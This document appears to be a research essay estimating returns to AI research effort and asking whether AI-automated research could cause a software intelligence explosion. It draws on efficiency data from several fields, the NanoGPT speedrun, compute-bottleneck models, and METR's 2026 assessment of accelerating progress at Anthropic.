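### Four other kinds of software

For most software, researchers know only roughly how much efficiency improved over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues studied four such areas of software and measured effort by the number of people who published papers on each subject. They started with a range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and used the average rate of progress to narrow it.

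| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r from dividing growth rates | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

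In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, efficiency here means how little experience it needs. SAT solvers work out whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, such as scheduling deliveries.

Fast progress doesn't necessarily mean high returns to research effort. Computer vision improved about eight times as fast as linear programming, but dividing growth rates gives almost the same r for both. The figures imply that the number of vision researchers grew by nearly 90% a year, compared with less than 8% for linear programming. Vision may have improved faster mainly because far more people joined the field.

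The differences between the four fields are not clearly larger than the noise, since an r of 1.5, for example, lies inside all four intervals. The doubling time for SAT solvers, the apparent exception, is the least reliable of the four. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a statement in another paper that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, assuming that hardware doubled every two years.

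Stockfish and SAT solvers differ more clearly. A 90% interval for Stockfish would run from about 0.58 to 1.07, entirely below the interval for SAT solvers. But one estimate measures effort by tests and the other by authors, which may explain the gap. These figures are too imprecise to confirm Bostrom's claim that recalcitrance varies greatly between systems, though it could be true.

Davidson and Houlden started their forecast from the vision estimate, whose interval extends below 1 even before any of their five adjustments. The intervals assume that Jones's formula is correct and that author counts track effort. Neither assumption can be tested with only one average rate of progress per field.

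### Language models

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. They first repeated the method used for computer vision, this time using papers on language processing and deep learning. The central estimate was higher than for vision or reinforcement learning, and the 90% interval was above 1.

They then replaced paper counts with data on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. They expressed growth as continuous rates, in which a rate of 1.1 means that something triples in a year:

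- OpenAI's compute grew at a rate of 1.3, or about 3.7-fold a year.
- Its staff grew at 0.85, or about 2.3-fold a year.
- The efficiency of language-model training grew at 1.1, or 3-fold a year.

To combine compute and staff, they weighted each by its share of research spending. They guessed that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of the total and used 67%. This relies on the economic assumption that companies in competitive markets spend on each input in proportion to how much it contributes. The growth of research effort is then:

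0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. The weights make little difference, since r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 over the whole range of guesses. The rate of software progress matters much more:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Continuous growth rate | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| 3 times | 1.1 | 0.96 |
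| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 50 times | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The row for a tenfold gain shows Ho's best guess in 2026, and the lowest and highest rows show the ends of his 80% interval. Uncertainty about past efficiency gains alone could therefore put r well below or well above 1. These values also describe a period when compute for experiments was growing fast. Ho and Whitfill would cut them by about two-thirds for a fixed stock of chips.

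This calculation also divides one growth rate by another, so it has the same weakness seen in the Stockfish example. It assumes that software has improved at a constant rate, but reasoning models may have sped up the improvement. If language models are still in an early period of easy gains, the true r is lower than the estimate in the table.

### Errors in measuring effort

Ideas from outside a field can make estimates of r too low. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and came largely from computer vision. OpenAI also builds on academic research that its staff and compute figures leave out. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort inside AI companies. If so, including it would lower the growth rate of total effort and raise r. If total effort had grown at 0.8 instead of 1.15, their estimate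 of r would rise from 0.96 to about 1.4.

The size of this correction is hard to determine. Counting every computer vision paper would include much work that never helped language models. Academic ideas may also be less useful to large companies, because many of them fail at the scale those companies use for training.

Erdil and colleagues describe a related problem in new fields, where the estimate of r depends on whose work is counted. The number of people working on the leading chess programs can grow much faster than the number working on game-playing programs in general, because it starts from a lower base. A narrow count therefore gives a lower r than a broad one, and researchers can rarely tell from the data which count is right.

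Paper counts may have the opposite effect and make r look too high. They leave out experimental compute and the work companies keep secret. Both have probably grown faster than the number of papers in recent years, so the counts understate the growth of effort. This might help explain why Ho and Whitfill got a higher estimate from papers than from OpenAI's staff and compute.

Rising salaries and less productive recruits can make research effort seem to grow faster than it does, and Bloom and colleagues faced both problems too. Correcting for either would raise r. Since the known errors bias the estimates in both directions, there is no good reason to confidently adjust them up or down.

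### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest avoids some of these problems because it records every successful improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun (Jordan 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*), contestants race to train a small language model to a prediction error of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Everyone must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and leave the streams of training and test text unchanged. The starting point was a copy of GPT-2's smallest version, which took 45 minutes to train.

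METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, including the starting point. The time had fallen to 1.43 minutes. The lowest published time is now 6.7 seconds, which Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, announced on 28 October. Combining these histories shows how many new records it took to halve the training time:

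| Period | Training time | New records | Records per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 45 minutes to 3 minutes | 19 | 5 |
| Mid-January 2025 to March 2026 | 3 minutes to 86 seconds | 57 | 54 |
| The next 14 records | 86 to 68 seconds | 14 | 40 |
| The latest two records | 68 to 6.7 seconds | 2 | 0.6 |

The estimate of r depends heavily on the last two of more than ninety records. If each record counts as one unit of effort, cumulative effort doubled twice between January 2025 and March 2026 while training speed doubled only once. That gives an r of about 0.5, which looked like a clear case of diminishing returns. Including the last two records extends the calculation to October 2026 and raises r to about 2.1.

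Progress had also resumed after an earlier pause. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the speedrun record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. One commenter had thought the contest was exhausted after a 15-fold improvement in about eight months.

The latest record resembles Bostrom's missing insight, but it also draws on resources that earlier entries had barely used. Brunborg used the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. By comparison, the record-holding model in early 2025 trained on 0.73 billion tokens.

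The hints help most with text that recurs occasionally, such as quotations, standard phrases and advertisements. On some passages that appear only a few times in the table's source text, they lowered the prediction error from 3.4–4.6 to below 0.2. A large model trained on trillions of tokens would probably gain much less. The record that preceded Brunborg's reduced the time by 41%, but it combined several changes, including a new optimizer, lower-precision arithmetic and another table of short sequences. One record can therefore take far more work than another.

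Records are also a poor unit of effort because they leave out failed attempts and many rely on research done elsewhere. METR used an AI coding tool to classify the 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted techniques for 3-fold, and ideas invented for the contest for 1.6-fold. One contestant cut the time by about 30% by switching to a newly released library for attention, but the contest record includes only the work of switching, not of writing the library.

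Borrowing was most common at the beginning. Only one of the first 20 records was based on a newly invented idea, compared with a third of later records. The early records therefore seem to have taken little effort partly because other people had already done the research. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the efficiency of training models like GPT-2 grew only about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. The contest's pace up to March 2026 was about 6.5-fold a year.

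METR also found that simple and moderately difficult changes together produced about 21-fold of the total 31-fold improvement, but deeper ideas appeared both early and late. An early one was Muon, an optimizer that developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2. Others came after more than 50 records, so contestants still had substantial ideas even while the average gain was small.

AI agents make it possible to count failed attempts as well. A separate track of the contest allows changes only to the optimizer, the model's starting parameter values and some other training settings, and scores entries by the number of training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two kinds of coding agent did about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using 14,000 chip-hours. The best result lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

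In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 AI models, the most successful run used Anthropic's Fable 5. The published scores imply that it started from about 3,290 steps and reached 3,010 in the first day. A further improvement of about the same size, to 2,726, took another 7.7 days. This directly measures the increase in time needed for each gain, but the agents could change only a few parts of the system. The track's rules would not have allowed Brunborg's lookup table, for example.

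Gains on such a small model may not carry over to large ones. Jordan tested this in October 2024 by applying the contest's methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as many. The methods made this larger model 2.5 times cheaper to train to GPT-2's level on a test of common-sense reasoning. By then, the small model was training about 3.5 times as fast as at the start. Most of the early gain carried over to a modestly larger model, but leading models are far larger still, and Jordan expects some of the methods to stop working as models grow.

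## Whether more researchers help without more computing power

If AI takes over the research and developers get no more chips, research labour will keep growing but compute won't. Progress can then accelerate only if the extra labour makes up for the lack of additional compute.

Compute limits algorithmic progress partly because researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and these experiments use most of their compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%.

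Some gains also appear only in large training runs, like much of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. If a developer's training runs stop growing, its existing methods yield no more gains of this kind, however many researchers it has. Epoch AI notes that models of a software explosion omit this effect and at most include the compute for experiments. Anson Ho suspects that large improvements at a fixed training budget are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already, though he allows that much better researchers might find them.

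### The ceiling on progress

Economists often use a formula called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function to describe how two inputs combine. For AI research, it can be written as:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour. All three equal 1 today. α is the weight of compute, and ρ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other, so adding labour alone eventually stops helping.

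Suppose the weights are equal, ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, which leaves only 0.5 inside the brackets. The pace of progress then approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace, and cannot exceed that however many researchers are added.

| Increase in research labour | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
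| 1,000 times | 4.9 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 times | 20 times | 316 times |
| Unlimited | 5.7 times | 32 times | No limit |

Studies usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. It measures how strongly companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, there is a ceiling on how much research output can be gained by adding researchers without more compute.

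Economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With equal weights, these values imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI has used an estimate from US manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

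Once extra labour stopped helping, the pace of progress would fall below the ceiling, because each doubling of efficiency would still take more research than the last.

### A milder limit

When ρ is exactly zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = K^α L^(1 − α)

In this case, adding researchers alone can raise research effort without limit, but by less than adding researchers and compute together. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two-thirds, which leaves about one-third for labour. Doubling the number of researchers with compute fixed then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%. Holding compute fixed also multiplies r by one-third.

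Their central estimate of r for OpenAI, 0.96, therefore becomes about 0.32. The estimate of 2.0, which assumes that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, becomes about 0.67. Both are well below 1, so progress would slow. Progress would accelerate only if the original r were above 3. Given OpenAI's growth in staff and compute, efficiency would have to have grown more than about 31-fold a year, which is within Ho's 80% interval but far above his best guess of tenfold.

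The result is sensitive to the weights given to labour and compute. Davidson and Houlden assume the two matter equally, which would cut 2.0 only to 1.0, exactly at the threshold.

### What AI companies' choices imply

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In the terms of Jones's formula, they show that the condition for a software explosion depends on σ:

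| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Condition for an explosion with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's weight is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Improvements get easier to find as software improves (β below zero) |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because it would let even a fixed number of human researchers produce an explosion.

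The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for a given amount of research. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. If σ is 2.58, a company will use about six times as much compute per researcher, because 2^2.58 is about 6. If σ is zero, it won't change the mix.

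Whitfill and Wu found both of these values, depending on how they described the input. Their baseline model uses raw compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more of it that the two look like strong substitutes. An explosion would then need only an r above 1.

Their other model counts the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. The model estimates σ at −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It implies that extra researchers would add almost nothing without more large experiments.

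The second result is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. That estimate of σ can therefore change only with staff numbers, wages and prices, so it contains no direct information about how companies changed their experiments. The assumed ratio also conflicts sharply with the estimate that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, although the two figures may define training differently. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if the error were constant, but could seriously bias it if the true ratio changed over time.

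The baseline result is also fragile. With a different measure of compute prices, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, though the uncertainty range includes 1. Adding training compute to the analysis also changed the result completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now say it is not obvious what formula describes how people, AI and compute combine in research.

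### Whether experiments can get cheaper

Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks economic estimates exaggerate the problem. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies redesign their work to use whichever input is plentiful. He expects AI researchers to redesign theirs in days or weeks.

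He also finds low ceilings implausible. After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do, he concluded that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value in this range makes little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude, but in the table, with 1,000 times as much labour, the pace is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at −0.2.

His best argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling disappears and the threshold returns to r = 1, with no reduction for fixed compute.

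This works only if running AI researchers and training experimental models become more efficient at the same rate. If running the researchers becomes efficient faster, and the inputs are complements, the number of experiments will still limit progress. It also fails if researchers must test ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones. Developers use efficiency gains to make those models more capable, so each experiment takes as much compute as before.

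Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute for about ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has therefore fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that progress does not strictly require near-frontier experiments, but it may still require fairly large ones. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, points out that leading companies now describe tests as small when they use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which few independent researchers could afford. A single company can also keep running the same number of large experiments if its budget grows, even as the number falls worldwide.

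A developer could avoid some of the problem by not making its largest model more capable for a while. Each efficiency gain would then reduce the computing power that experiments need, and the developer could later use the accumulated gains to build a better model.

Davidson tentatively gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Ho gave a similar gain a 15% chance, which is within that range, so their forecasts are much closer than you would expect from their arguments.

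### How much compute past discoveries used

Published research offers a rough check on how large experiments have to be. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, he estimated the total compute behind the experiments in the original paper and the capacity of the hardware. These are four examples:

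| Innovation | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Hardware capacity, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO, a way to divide a model's training between chips | Negligible | 50 |

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute. Many of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. But they may still need a lot of chips, as ZeRO did.

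Barnett also found that limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This supports Davidson's case, since a company with 100,000 H100s could run 12,500 projects at once with eight H100s each.

However, the catalogue leaves out failed ideas, earlier research and later tests at larger scale. When most ideas fail, this omitted work could take far more compute than the successful experiments. The catalogue also gives every innovation equal weight, whether it saved 1% or 90% of training compute. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would have tried to use them more carefully, so the published totals may exceed what the discoveries required.

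The compute used to develop each innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none, while the compute a dollar buys has grown only 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The growth could mean that the remaining ideas need larger tests, or just that researchers use the chips they have. Barnett finds that projects with more hardware used more total compute, which fits either explanation.

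### Ideas that fail at larger scale

Josephson, who worked on Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, is more pessimistic. He attributes perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains to advances that help little or not at all in small models, and infers that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop them.

A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* objects that researchers first found the transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and multi-query attention using only around 10^19 FLOP. Current leading training runs use about ten million times as much. The commenter argues that an idea can work less well in a small model, as long as small tests can predict that it will work in a large one. Barnett's figure for the transformer supports this objection.

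Such predictions often fail, though. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI adds that some ideas have the opposite problem, such as training with human feedback and training models to reason, which would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very important in much larger models.

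Suppose 100 ideas look promising in small tests, but only five of them would work at full scale. A company with enough compute for 20 large tests will find one of those five on average. With ten times as many researchers, it might have 1,000 promising ideas, but it can still test only 20 and will still find one that works on average. To find more, its researchers must get better at choosing which ideas to test.

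### Testing researchers with a fixed budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether better researchers can do more with the same compute. Each participant chose experiments for eight machine-learning tasks, with 40 hours of computing time on one H100 per task. A separate AI model wrote all the code, so performance depended mainly on how well participants chose experiments and interpreted the results. The comparison group was 24 human experts, with at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline.

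An AI that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. On these tasks, replacing GPT-4 with Opus 5.5 helped about as much as making the chip 80 times faster. This is strong evidence that better research judgment can replace a lot of compute at small scale.

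Extra thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, and it more often predicted results in advance and decided when to stop an experiment. But the 95% interval for that factor is 0.86 to 2.18, so the longer thinking may not have raised the multiplier.

The advantage is smaller when measured by final results. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023. Matching an expert sooner seems easier than getting far beyond one. Jaffe and Sherburn found no fundamentally new component in any of the 540 AI submissions they classified, or in any of the human ones.

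The tasks also had clear scores and used a single chip, so they didn't test whether researchers can predict what will work in a very large model. In versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the human experts hadn't tried these harder versions.

Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct experiment, in which researchers receive randomly assigned compute budgets and produce as many software improvements as they can. Comparing the groups would show how much a shortage of compute holds researchers back. They also suggest testing how reliably ideas carry over from small training runs to large ones, which only a few companies could do at full scale. A cheaper option is to check whether past advances came mainly from the organisations with the most compute or repeatedly from the same people.

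Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials in 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues still described such trials as proposals in September 2026. The tools for running them with AI agents as the researchers now exist. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI agent a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and experimenters can change the budget while keeping everything else the same.

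*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares repeated attempts by the same AI coding agents and finds that attempts using more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. Compute use was not randomly assigned, so it is unclear whether the extra compute produced the better scores or agents kept going when their search was already going well.

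## What has happened since AI systems joined the research

Randomised trials of AI researchers are still mostly proposals, but one AI company, Anthropic, has let outsiders examine its internal records. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. METR's evaluators guess that AI's help with the research explains most of the difference.

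### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not request or receive access to unreleased models, so they relied on Anthropic's own test scores for those.

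The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Version of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
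| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3. It suggests that the lower estimate of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

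Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Compute may still have been growing, so METR's assessment can't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, the case Davidson and Houlden modelled.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It also reports that AI working on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

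According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments already cancels out the benefit of extra research labour. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, and most of the other evidence METR found most informative, saying these details could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore lack the figures most useful for estimating recalcitrance.

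### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed when reasoning models appeared in 2024. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of that change, and Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not yet good enough to cause it.

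This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, since OpenAI had already sped up during much of the comparison period. It is a serious alternative explanation for how Anthropic's acceleration began. METR's claim is mainly about why the faster pace has continued, but METR's reasons are in the redacted material, so outsiders can't easily decide between the two explanations.

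Another possibility is that scores jumped once, without any change in the underlying pace, because Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier Opus models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could support this interpretation, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. This version also fits the data well, though it rests on few models, and it still shows a substantial acceleration.

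The index is harder to interpret than a measure of speed or weight. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size. A ten-point gain from a low score may not be the same amount of improvement as a ten-point gain from a high score. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many index points per year, and the same models might show a different acceleration on another scale. METR also notes that the best models are close to the maximum score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

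### What a doubled pace implies about recalcitrance

If METR is right about AI's role, the additional research effort has produced more progress. That is evidence against extreme diminishing returns, in which more effort achieves almost nothing. However, outsiders can't calculate r from this because they don't know how much effort rose.

Suppose AI raised Anthropic's effective research effort fourfold, and the pace of software progress doubled before further improvements became harder to find. In Jones's formula, the pace is proportional to effort raised to the power λ, so 4^λ = 2 and λ is 0.5. If effort had risen 16-fold and the pace had still only doubled, λ would be 0.25.

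Even a reliable value of λ would not answer the main question, because r also depends on β, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If λ is 0.5, r is 2 when β is 0.25 and 0.5 when β is 1. The initial doubling of the pace would look the same in both cases, and the difference would appear later, as the easier improvements ran out.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, tries to infer the missing growth in effort with a three-step calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

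1. **From overall progress to software progress.** Effective compute depends on both training compute and software efficiency. If AI speeds up only software, software progress must more than double for overall progress to double. For example, if compute and efficiency each used to triple every year, effective compute grew ninefold. Twice that pace is 81-fold a year. If compute still triples, efficiency must now improve 27-fold, which is three times its old exponential rate. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a speed-up of two to three times.
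2. **From software progress to labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula. Doubling the pace through labour alone then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. **Allowing for harder problems.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that AI may now be multiplying research labour by about ten.

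Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

The third step depends heavily on r. Suppose efficiency tripled each year before the acceleration, λ is 1, and the faster pace has lasted six months. Jones's formula then gives the following increases in labour, compared with what Anthropic would have had without AI:

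| Speed-up of software progress | Labour needed at the start | After six months, if r = 2 | After six months, if r = 1 | After six months, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 7 times | 12 times | 36 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 81 times | 729 times |

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models, close to her own estimate. If that figure were accurate, r in this example would be 1 with a twofold speed-up and about 8 with a threefold one. Even an accurate figure would therefore be almost useless for estimating r while the speed-up is this uncertain.

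There are also good reasons to doubt the staff's figure. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, wording and limited choice of answers, and cited its own research on how poorly people judge AI's effect on their productivity. The newer reports may be better, but informal self-estimates are still weak evidence.

Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more as it improves. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Compounding would require AI's contribution to grow faster than the difficulty of further improvements, and her estimate of today's labour gain doesn't show that it will.

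Her Cobb-Douglas assumption also rules out a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. A ceiling would matter little with ten times as much labour but a lot with a thousand times as much. The extrapolation therefore depends on whether a ceiling exists, which we can't determine from Anthropic's record so far.

Still, AI seems to have sped up progress more than some people expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose argument about automating data work supports a fast takeoff, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

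### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety plans. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that a company-wide doubling of progress meets the threshold if three conditions hold:

- Progress in one year equals two years' progress at the old pace, even compared with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much.
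- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Anthropic can count a doubling that it observes or expects. Counting expected doublings matters because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for a clear trend would learn of an acceleration late.

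Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in its public risk report of August 2026. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

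On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on models it expects to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covered only that model.

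The announcement adds little evidence that outsiders can check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. But since the policy requires that further acceleration seem likely, the decision shows that Anthropic expects research effort to grow faster than the difficulty of improvement. Even so, r could be 1 or lower, because growth in Anthropic's supply of chips could make up for it.

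### Improvements found by AI

The individual gains that developers have publicly credited to AI are small. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes many versions of a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The model's design and the calculation itself stayed the same.

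A developer would need about 110 separate savings of 1% to triple the efficiency of its software, even if they all combined perfectly, which changes to a transformer often don't. AI agents can search for large numbers of such savings, but each saving still has to work alongside the others.

The best-documented cases of 2026 are also changes within existing designs. For example, coding agents set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun by adjusting training settings, and an agent made a data-selection method by combining two ideas.

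So far, there is no public case of AI discovering the kind of design that Bostrom and Byrnes thought could make progress suddenly easy, but these examples don't show that AI can't find a new architecture. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, neither AI nor human experts produced a fundamentally new component. Between 2012 and 2023, people made only one architecture change as valuable as the transformer. Companies also have good reasons to keep their best discoveries secret.

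AI could double the pace of research without making such discoveries. If it writes code, runs experiments and finds bugs much faster than people do, human researchers can test more of their own ideas. This fits METR's finding that AI does not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training.

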